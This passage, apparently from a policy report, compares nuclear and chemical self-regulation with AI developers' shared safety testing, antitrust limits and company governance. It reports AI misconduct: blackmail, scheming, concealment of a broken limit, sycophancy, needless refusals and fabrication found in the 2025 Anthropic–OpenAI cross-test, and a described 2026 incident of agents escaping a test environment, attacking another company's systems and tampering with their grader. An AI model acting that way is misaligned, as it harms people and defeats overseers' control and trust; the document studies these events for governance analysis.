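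Corrected beliefs help to explain why both programmes began, because companies in each industry learned from a disaster that the public would judge them together. Since both industries learned this, it can't explain why the chemical programme was weaker. The utilities had much better information about one another, because every chief executive learned how inspectors had rated every other plant, while chemical companies assessed themselves. If poor information had been the chemical industry's main problem, certification should have helped, although competitors learn much less from a certificate than from an INPO grade.

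Both industries also tried to change their members' identity. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop describe Responsible Care as an attempt at "a fundamental change in corporate culture", and the American chemical association held thousands of meetings a year where members could discuss their problems. Codes and meetings evidently weren't enough to make members cut pollution faster than other companies. The nuclear industry went further by having people from different utilities inspect plants together, sometimes for years. The contrast between the two industries is therefore weaker evidence against the idea that long joint work changes what people want.

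Outside sanctions best fit the contrast between the two industries, but having a regulator was not enough. The NRC could already close plants before 1979, when safety practices were, in Rees's account, appalling, and chemical companies had the EPA. INPO differed by linking the utilities' judgement of one another to penalties from outside. A bad grade could raise a utility's insurance premiums, and INPO would tell the NRC about a serious problem if the utility didn't. A chemical company that did badly on its self-assessment faced little more than an awkward conversation.

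King and Lenox similarly proposed that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. The studies of certification suggest that third-party checks do little without such pressure.

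New reactor companies provide another test because they have no experience of Three Mile Island and no long history of cooperating. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit fully because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC plans fewer inspections, partly because its chairman considers the industry's safety culture strong. If standards hold under lighter regulation, that will support Rees's argument about professional identity.

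The comparison is limited because it covers only two programmes, which also differed in the number of companies, the strength of competition and the variety of their technology. Researchers have also judged them by different results. INPO's reputation rests on reliable plants and few accidents, which utilities want for their own benefit, while Responsible Care did worst on pollution, which mainly harms others. On accidents alone, the difference may be smaller.

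### What a law adds

Responsible Care lacked the kind of legal backing that FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, has. A chemical company could leave its trade association and go on selling chemicals. Federal securities law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to FINRA, and a firm that loses its membership generally can't go on serving the public. FINRA can also fine firms and bar individuals from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and reviews its penalties.

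The SEC also tried a voluntary approach in 2004, when it let the largest investment banks join a programme under which they assessed their own risks. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had failed to prepare for a fall in house prices. If AI developers copied FINRA's committees and rulebook without its statute, their standards body would have only the powers its members gave it.

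### Where AI developers fit

Frontier AI developers resemble the utilities in some ways and the chemical companies in others.

| Condition | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 26 in 2011 | About 1,500, with 130 to 160 in Responsible Care | A handful |
| Competition for customers | Little at first | Direct | Direct |
| Effect of one company's disaster on the rest | Could stop the whole industry | Damages a shared reputation | Damages a shared reputation and may bring new laws |
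| Technology | A few known designs at fixed sites | Varied processes | Similar methods that change within months |
| Who checks safety | Other utilities, insurers and the regulator | At first the company itself, later also outside certifiers | Mostly the company itself, with some outside evaluators |
| What follows a bad result | Higher premiums or a shutdown | Pressure from other companies | Mostly bad publicity and lawsuits |

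Frontier AI developers have the advantage of being few. Their chief executives could meet in one room and hear how each company's models had performed, and engineers from one company know enough to inspect another's work. But INPO's inspectors rarely had to worry about giving away commercial secrets. The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* made the same point about oil companies, which have more trade secrets to protect than regulated utilities and more reason to fear antitrust law. INPO's insistence on secrecy would also be harder to defend in AI, where the public has no equivalent of the NRC's resident inspectors, who know each plant.

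Developers could copy the connection to insurance without waiting for a new regulator. If they formed a mutual insurer that saw their test results and based premiums on them, a company that neglected testing would pay more, and the others would have a financial reason to watch it. The premiums would matter only if developers expected courts to make them pay for the harm they cause, because a company that expects to escape liability has little need for insurance.

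Responsible Care's history is also a reason to be cautious about judging an AI standards body by its membership list. The companies that join may be the most careful, or the ones that most need protection from critics. There are too few developers to tell statistically which is the case. Researchers would have to record how each company tested its models before it joined, then look for changes that its earlier plans don't explain.

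## How far AI companies have shared safety testing

Frontier AI developers began organising shared safety work in July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum funds research and circulates recommended practices. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about flaws in their models, threats from people misusing them, and worrying new abilities.

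None of this requires a member to open its models to a rival. Each company decides what to report, and outsiders can't tell what it leaves out, so the Forum is closer to the chemical industry's early self-assessments than to INPO's inspections. A company also loses little by warning others about a new way of tricking models, because the same trick often works on several companies' products. Companies may cooperate partly because they better understand these shared risks, but political pressure better explains the timing. Five days before the four founders announced the Forum, they and three other companies promised the White House that they would set up or join a body of this kind.

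### The 2025 cross-test

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's results on 27 August in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, and OpenAI (2025) published its results the same day. The companies had exchanged results beforehand to avoid serious misunderstandings.

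Anthropic tested the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, as well as o3 and o4-mini, which reasoned through a problem before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale, and the testers used the same APIs as paying customers. Each company relaxed some safety filters outside its models that would have blocked the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and people using ChatGPT or the Claude app might not have seen the same behaviour.

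Anthropic mostly tested how the models behaved in difficult simulated situations. A version of Claude Opus 4 trained only to be helpful played the user and simulated the environment, starting from 250 prompts. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude also scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. On most measures, o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's best models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than the Claude models to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests.

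OpenAI tested whether the Claude models put their operator's instructions above a user's, whether they kept to their rules under pressure, and whether they made up facts. It had also designed 13 scenarios with Apollo Research to test for scheming, which is when a model breaks a rule or promise to reach a goal and may then lie about it.

| Tester | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Excessive agreement with users | Some in every model, though less of a problem in o3 |
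| Anthropic | Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | About 4 per cent of conversations for o3, under 1 per cent for Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic | Blackmail in a fictional scenario adapted for reasoning models | 9 per cent of runs for o3, 1 per cent for o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret from users | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70 per cent; o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made up more |
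| OpenAI | Scheming, with 100 runs of each scenario | Almost no difference between the two companies' models |

Both companies warned against using these figures to rank the models. Anthropic ran many of its tests in a text-only format built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using software tools in about 6 per cent of conversations. OpenAI's tests may have been biased against its own models, because many of the prompts came from people attacking those models and could miss weaknesses that only Claude had. Results also depended on the method. When Anthropic let another automated auditor choose its own lines of attack, 50 times per model, o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models.

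OpenAI and Anthropic did not get equal access to each other's models. OpenAI could read and quote passages of Claude's reasoning, including some in which Opus 4 planned to avoid admitting that it had broken a limit. Anthropic could not use tests that depended on seeing a model's private reasoning. It went ahead with the testing anyway, which suggests that it did not insist on equal access.

### What the cross-test cost

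Neither company gave up much. A determined customer could have run most of the same tests, and both companies had newer models by the time they published the results. Neither company agreed to delay a release or fix the problems the other found.

Such an exercise is easy to arrange because it requires little trust. In the earlier stag hunt, a company that tested while its rival skipped got 0, compared with 2 if both skipped, and it needed to be two-thirds sure that its rival would test. If the tests cover only released models, a company that tests alone might still get 1.8. The trust threshold then falls to about 17 per cent, so companies that barely trust each other could still cooperate. The success of the 2025 exercise is therefore weak evidence that companies would give each other access to unreleased models.

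Safety cooperation survived a commercial dispute. *Wired* reported in early August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still provide access for safety evaluations, and both safety reports appeared later that month. The companies could keep safety work separate from their rivalry, at least when they gave up little by doing so.

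OpenAI and Anthropic both learned something from the exercise but drew different conclusions about repeating it. OpenAI found the tests mostly straightforward to run and thought common software would make them easier. Bowman and colleagues wrote that direct coordination takes substantial effort and expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They thought publishing test materials publicly would reach more developers.

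Changed beliefs explain this episode well enough. Each company had reason to think that a rival's staff would notice things its own had missed, and no law required the tests. Anthropic published some results that made OpenAI look better, including one in which Claude models were better than OpenAI's at secretly carrying out a harmful side task, mostly because the Claude models handled the test software better. Publishing these results might be a sign of a genuine interest in safety, but a company that wanted customers to believe its other results would have published them too.

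### Unreleased models and the government

Developers have been more willing to show unreleased models to the US government than to each other. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the three companies agreed in May 2026 to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the centre since 2024, renegotiated their agreements. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments.

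The companies risk less by showing their work to a government tester, which does not sell a competing model. They also had a reason to stay on good terms with the government, because reports the day before had described a possible executive order making such reviews compulsory. A company that volunteers can hope to influence the rules or avoid them, so outside pressure probably explains these agreements better than a change in what the companies want.

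The companies' lobbying that summer fits the same explanation. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders dislike each other, were both urging officials to extend government reviews to competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI. Some of those competitors replied that the government should concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the most capable and so perhaps the most dangerous. Each side had a reasonable safety argument for the rule that would burden its competitors more. If OpenAI and Anthropic had cared only about how much reviews burdened them, they would have had less reason to push for reviews of their competitors.

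### The call to slow down

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, and they tried to tamper with the software that was grading them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, says OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by trial and error) and stopped work on its next model, Astra. OpenAI gave up development time, but only temporarily, since it had released Astra models by November. The pause does not show that OpenAI's priorities had changed, because the company had new information about its systems and faced legal and political trouble.

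Dario Amodei cited the break-in on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also argued that AI was speeding up the development of its successors faster than safety research could keep up. He proposed three escalating steps rather than a halt, beginning with independent evaluators who would work inside each company with access like that of employees. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems* reports that Sam Altman promised within hours to give evaluators the same access at OpenAI, and that Elon Musk, who has quarrelled publicly with both men, soon wrote "Dario is right."

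Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had a working group. On 15 September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three had been discussing safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The talks therefore probably began after the July break-in but before Amodei's essay. The essay may have made them easier to acknowledge in public.

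In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He also suggested that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. A company in a stag hunt would want such a law because it could slow down without being overtaken, but so would a leading company that wanted to keep its lead. Anthropic gave up little by proposing the wait. It would have given far better evidence of its interests if it had begun to wait on its own while rivals went ahead.

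### Two unfinished agreements

The binding cross-testing agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated in 2026 would have left them only slightly more exposed than what they accepted in 2025. It covered API access to commercial models, with a promise to keep no data. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short item on a Chinese financial news site, reports that it excluded unreleased models. The main change was the contract, which would have given each company a legal remedy if the other misused its access.

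There is no good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the agreement to verify each other's AI models. *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, the Korean broadcaster SBS's account of The Information's reporting, dates the negotiations to early 2026. Its source did not know whether the companies had finished the agreement before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. Both companies declined to comment. Ehsan wrote that they had dropped the agreement, but he relied on a podcast's summary, which gave no reason. Because the talks date to early 2026, the July break-in cannot have prompted them. The companies were probably trying to repeat an exercise that both had found useful.

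It is less clear why the companies would fail to complete an agreement that exposed so little. Ehsan points to distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. A promise to keep no data would reduce that risk, but the other side would have trouble checking it. Liability may also be an obstacle. Musk has argued that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had warned it of a danger, because the warning would be on record.

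This added liability depends on what the company does with the warning. Suppose a rival has a one-in-ten chance of finding a serious flaw, that the company would release the model unrepaired in one such case out of five, and that the warning would add $5 billion to the damages. The expected cost is then 0.1 × 0.2 × $5 billion, or $100 million. For a company that always repaired serious flaws, it would be close to zero. Companies that expect to ignore some warnings therefore have the most reason to fear liability. But a careful company might also worry that a rival would exaggerate minor flaws and leave a record that looked bad in court. To address this, the contract could let an independent evaluator decide which warnings were serious.

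Ehsan thinks only a rule that applies to every company would solve the problem, because a company that stays out of testing avoids creating a written record. However, a jury might also blame a developer for refusing tests that its competitors accepted. If most developers joined, staying out could become the riskier choice.

The three companies' plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI was also unfinished in early December 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. Nine days later, the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. None of them appears to have announced a launch since.

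The companies had first wanted a body under federal oversight. Stan writes that this plan stalled because a draft executive order lacked support within the Trump administration. Stan also writes that nobody had yet said how the new body would enforce its rules. Unlike a FINRA member, a developer could leave the body and stay in business.

The companies had asked for government involvement, so it would be wrong to conclude that they chose self-regulation only to avoid it. The plan doesn't show that their interests had changed either, because three companies that feared both another accident and badly drafted laws would have had good reason to write standards first. So far they have given up staff time and some freedom to criticise one another. A published rule that delayed one of their own releases would be a larger concession.

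### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law could affect both agreements. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as plain price-fixing, without considering possible benefits, but they judge most joint projects by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Plaintiffs who win private antitrust suits can collect three times their losses, so even a small chance of losing a suit may worry a company.

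Sharing safety tests carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow down together. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, compares exchanging information about model flaws, accidents and defences to sharing information about cybersecurity threats, which US agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Rivals that discuss release dates, investment or the pace of development come much closer to agreeing to limit output, though each company may decide on its own to slow down.

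This distinction partly reconciles Lehane's view with Amodei's. Lehane compared the companies' safety talks to cooperation between airlines and saw no need for a waiver, while Amodei wanted one so that the companies could coordinate their pace. Both could be right about the law. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, so at least some of them wanted much more than permission to test.

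Officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption looked like "moat-digging", a way for established companies to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested existing law could allow for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. His department was considering new guidance. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether coordinated delays needed special protection.

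Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data. A person familiar with the bill told Bloomberg that it had become part of the annual defence bill. According to Holland & Knight, existing laws on joint research and production only partly protect such projects.

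Developers could still face private lawsuits even if officials issued guidance. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the four consumers suing the developers based their complaint largely on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. A chief executive who publicly expresses willingness to slow down may reassure rivals but also give plaintiffs evidence.

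Still, antitrust law is a poor explanation for why the companies haven't finished a cross-testing agreement. The same companies tested each other's models in 2025, and officials have since said they see room for such work. A developer that is still worried can ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. If companies keep blaming antitrust law for the lack of shared testing but never request a letter, outsiders will have reason to suspect that something else is stopping them.

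### Public promises and Meta's position

The White House Accord of 29 September committed Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to four controls, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists as internal monitoring, a team to check it, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a lenient auditor.

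At a meeting on 3 December, the six companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. These deadlines at least let outsiders see whether a company is late. But most of the measures concern what each company does internally, and none requires it to let a competitor test its models.

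In Paris on 9 November, seven companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed a text supporting independent evaluations and a public directory of non-sensitive results. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. Both texts are shallow agreements so far, and both came after governments had brought the companies together. Outside pressure best explains why the companies signed, and the terms may be weak because that pressure was weak.

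Meta's choices fit this explanation. It joined the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House Accord, neither of which carries penalties. In July 2025, however, it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. The code gives developers a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter provides for independent outside evaluation in many cases. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

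Meta is also not among the three companies reportedly planning the Standards Authority. Its absence could mean that it objected, was not invited, or was waiting to see the terms. A company that is behind has less to gain from standards the leaders write, but it may also have honest doubts about them. Meta was still subject to the AI Act after refusing the European code, so its refusal is better evidence of its view of the code than of its view of safety.

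### What METR saw and what it could publish

Anthropic has shared more with an independent evaluator, METR, than with any rival. For an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

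METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that publishing it could speed up other developers. This may well be true, since other developers could use a description of what makes research faster. But a company that cared only about its lead would have the same reason to redact the evidence, so the redactions alone can't show whether safety or its lead mattered more to Anthropic.

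METR was nevertheless able to publish its main estimate and criticise its host, saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A company that wanted only a favourable review would have had reason to choose a more compliant evaluator, so this is some evidence that Anthropic wanted a real assessment, or at least wanted others to believe the result.

Shared testing is difficult because rivals now have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. If METR assessed every leading developer in the same way, each could learn whether the others' research was accelerating, but not how. The danger in the race models described earlier would remain, because a company that discovered it was almost level with a competitor might cut corners on safety to get ahead.

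### The dispute over perplexity

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. As a yardstick, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words or word fragments, it is

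exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th item before seeing it. If a model always gives the correct next item a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. With a probability of one in four, it is 4, so a lower number means better prediction.

Testers can calculate perplexity without arguing over how to grade an answer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit based on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text. Two models could therefore have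 the same perplexity even if only one could run a long cyberattack.

If the disagreement is about facts, experiments could help settle it. The companies could measure several models' perplexity and test how well it predicts the models' performance on dangerous tasks. The companies may also disagree because any measure will restrict some of them more than others. A perplexity limit would be less restrictive for a developer that gets most of its progress from reinforcement learning. Nothing published so far shows which company such a limit would favour.

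Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet accepted a limit that would stop it from training or releasing a model. OpenAI has made a proposal, and Anthropic has published figures that its competitors can study. Anthropic made a small, unreciprocated concession by publishing them without waiting for OpenAI to do the same, but doing so also helped it argue against OpenAI's proposal.

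## Whether AI companies' interests can change

Whether OpenAI or Anthropic would accept a limit that stopped a release depends partly on who decides. Founders, staff, directors and investors want different things, and a company's interests depend on whose wishes prevail. Suppose four of a company's seven directors put growth first and three put safety first. If one of the four retires and is replaced by someone who puts safety first, the company's priorities reverse even though no director has changed their mind.

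Constructivists describe socialisation as working mostly by changing people's minds, but the better-documented changes at OpenAI and Anthropic are staff departures and rewritten company rules.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise would typically take effect when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. A company that truly ranked outcomes this way would have no reason to race a careful rival, because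 the rival's success would be as good as its own. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, its enmity towards that rival would be zero.

The Charter gave outsiders no clear way to enforce the promise. OpenAI would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and would work out the details in case-by-case agreements. Two companies with the same clause could each decide that the other didn't qualify and keep racing. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions.

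The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the old Charter's promise to help the leading project (Euronews, 2026). Sam Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy was to share the technology so widely that nobody had the ring. If he believes this, he has a reason unrelated to profit for dropping the promise, since helping the leading project would give it the ring. The change was also convenient for a company with strong rivals. But OpenAI still had the old Charter on its website in June 2026, so it hadn't clearly withdrawn the promise.

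OpenAI once limited its investors' profits as well. It explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a cap on returns would reduce the temptation to chase unlimited value and release something catastrophically dangerous. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a condition that the directors consider only the mission, not investors' returns, when they decide safety and security matters. Investors can therefore gain more from OpenAI's success than before, and the condition's effect depends largely on which decisions the directors classify as safety matters.

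OpenAI has also reworded its mission repeatedly, as *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording through the nonprofit's tax filings. In 2024 OpenAI cut the statement from several sentences to one, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and dropped the word "safely". However, the wording of a tax filing is poor evidence of what directors want, and OpenAI's Charter, which remained online, still discussed safety at length.

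The events of November 2023 are better evidence, because people had to act. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had no duty to increase profits, and they dismissed Altman, saying that they had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares, pressed for his return. He was back in five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. The directors had the legal power to decide, but the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them. The directors never publicly tied the dismissal to a particular danger, so this wasn't simply a conflict between safety and profit. But it does show that a board whose interests differ from those of staff and investors may be unable to act on its own.

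### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had written most of the Charter. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, this status requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

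The law doesn't rank the three interests that directors must balance, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how they do it. Public benefit corporation status mainly permits directors to consider more than shareholders' profit. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the sale of Twitter to explain this. Elon Musk offered far more than advisers thought the company was worth, so its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations against the price. The legal form therefore can't make leaders care about safety, though it helps those who already do to act on it.

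The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep such leaders in place. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect and remove a majority of the directors. But Boston 25 News reports that the trust chooses only three of the seven directors alone, while shareholders choose another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. If the founders and the trustees disagreed about delaying a model, the seventh director could have the deciding vote. The trust also has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

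Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. For now, the company's interests are therefore largely those of its seven founders, who have worked together for years. That should make its priorities more stable than those of a company that investors can take over. But if the founders came to value winning more than they once did, the trust might not be able to stop them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the founders' share starts to lapse when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. The trust's influence should then grow.

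### What the share sale changed

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public. The new shareholders can't outvote the founders, so the sale did little to change who controls the company, but it may have a larger effect on how much the company would lose by delaying.

Part of that cost was already fixed. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. If it pays in equal instalments, three months of computing costs between $11 billion and $16 billion, whether or not it is training a new model. During a pause, Anthropic could still use some of that computing to serve customers or do safety research. But its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so it needs rapid growth to meet these bills. Its directors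 therefore have more to lose by delaying a release than they did in 2023, even if they care about safety just as much.

Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity, which reduces what they personally gain from growth. But a founder who hopes to pay for medical research still wants the shares to be worth more. Anthropic told investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, and NDTV Profit notes that these could include delaying or abandoning business opportunities. Such a warning protects a company from lawsuits if it does put safety first, so it would be worth including even if the founders thought they would rarely do so.

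### The dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out which safeguards the company needed before its models reached each new level of danger. The company promised to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that promise with a set of recommendations for the whole industry, a smaller set of measures it would take regardless of what other companies did, and regular public reports on risk.

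Anthropic (2026) gave three connected reasons. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one did less to persuade other companies or governments than Anthropic had hoped. Second, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might not be able to build the safeguards needed at higher levels. The research organisation RAND, for example, had described its highest standard for protecting models from state hackers as "currently not possible".

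Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, mention another reason: Anthropic had an incentive to find that its models hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They also show that the promise had already been conditional. The first version of the policy let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, from October 2024, let Anthropic relax them if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

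Many people had nevertheless understood the promise as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic wrote in a LessWrong discussion of the essay that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. If the critic's account is right, some employees either thought the policy was stricter than what their leaders had written or wanted a sceptic to think so.

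In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in two situations. These are roughly models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic will delay such a model if it can't show that the model is safe and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one as capable. It will also delay if every competitor that has or will soon have one as capable can make a strong case for its own safety, and Anthropic can't yet match that case. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

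These conditions soon became relevant. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. OpenAI and Google had models close behind its own that month, so it could hardly claim a secure lead. There was also no common testing scheme to show whether its competitors were safe. Its promise to delay may therefore have no effect when the danger it was meant to address arrives. Shared testing could change this, because reliable evidence about rivals' safeguards would bring the second condition into force.

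### Is pausing alone futile?

The dropped promise has two main interpretations. On the first, Anthropic's interests never changed. It always meant to stay at the frontier, and it made a promise that required little sacrifice until it was about to constrain the company. On the second, Anthropic wanted to reduce the risk of catastrophe all along, but learned that others wouldn't follow and concluded that pausing alone would make the world less safe. Semafor's report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive questioning unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

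A simple model shows what the second argument requires. Suppose a careful company has a 40 per cent chance of being first to build a very powerful AI. The AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if the careful company builds it and a 20 per cent chance if a rival does. Pausing would halve the risk from the company's own AI to 5 per cent, but would reduce its chance of being first to 10 per cent. If rivals paused too, the total risk would be 8 per cent.

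| Choice | Calculation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% | 16% |
| Pause alone | 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20% | 18.5% |
| Pause, and rivals follow | Assumed | 8% |

Even a company that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would keep developing AI if it were sure that nobody would follow its pause. But if it thought that pausing had more than a 24 per cent chance of persuading the others, it should pause. Williams and Freund similarly argue, without numbers, that a real pause would have been a credible warning and might have led others to act. They still thought that openness about the constraints was better than a promise Anthropic was unlikely to keep.

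The argument also assumes that the company is safer than its rivals. If the probability of its AI causing a catastrophe were above 16.25 per cent, rather than 10 per cent, pausing would reduce the total risk even if no other company followed. A company that wants to continue has a motive to overestimate its own care and underestimate its influence, so it could make the wrong decision even if its concern for safety were sincere. An outside tester could correct the first of these errors by comparing the company with its rivals.

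Critics took roughly the first interpretation. On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signatories probably had different complaints, since some want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up.

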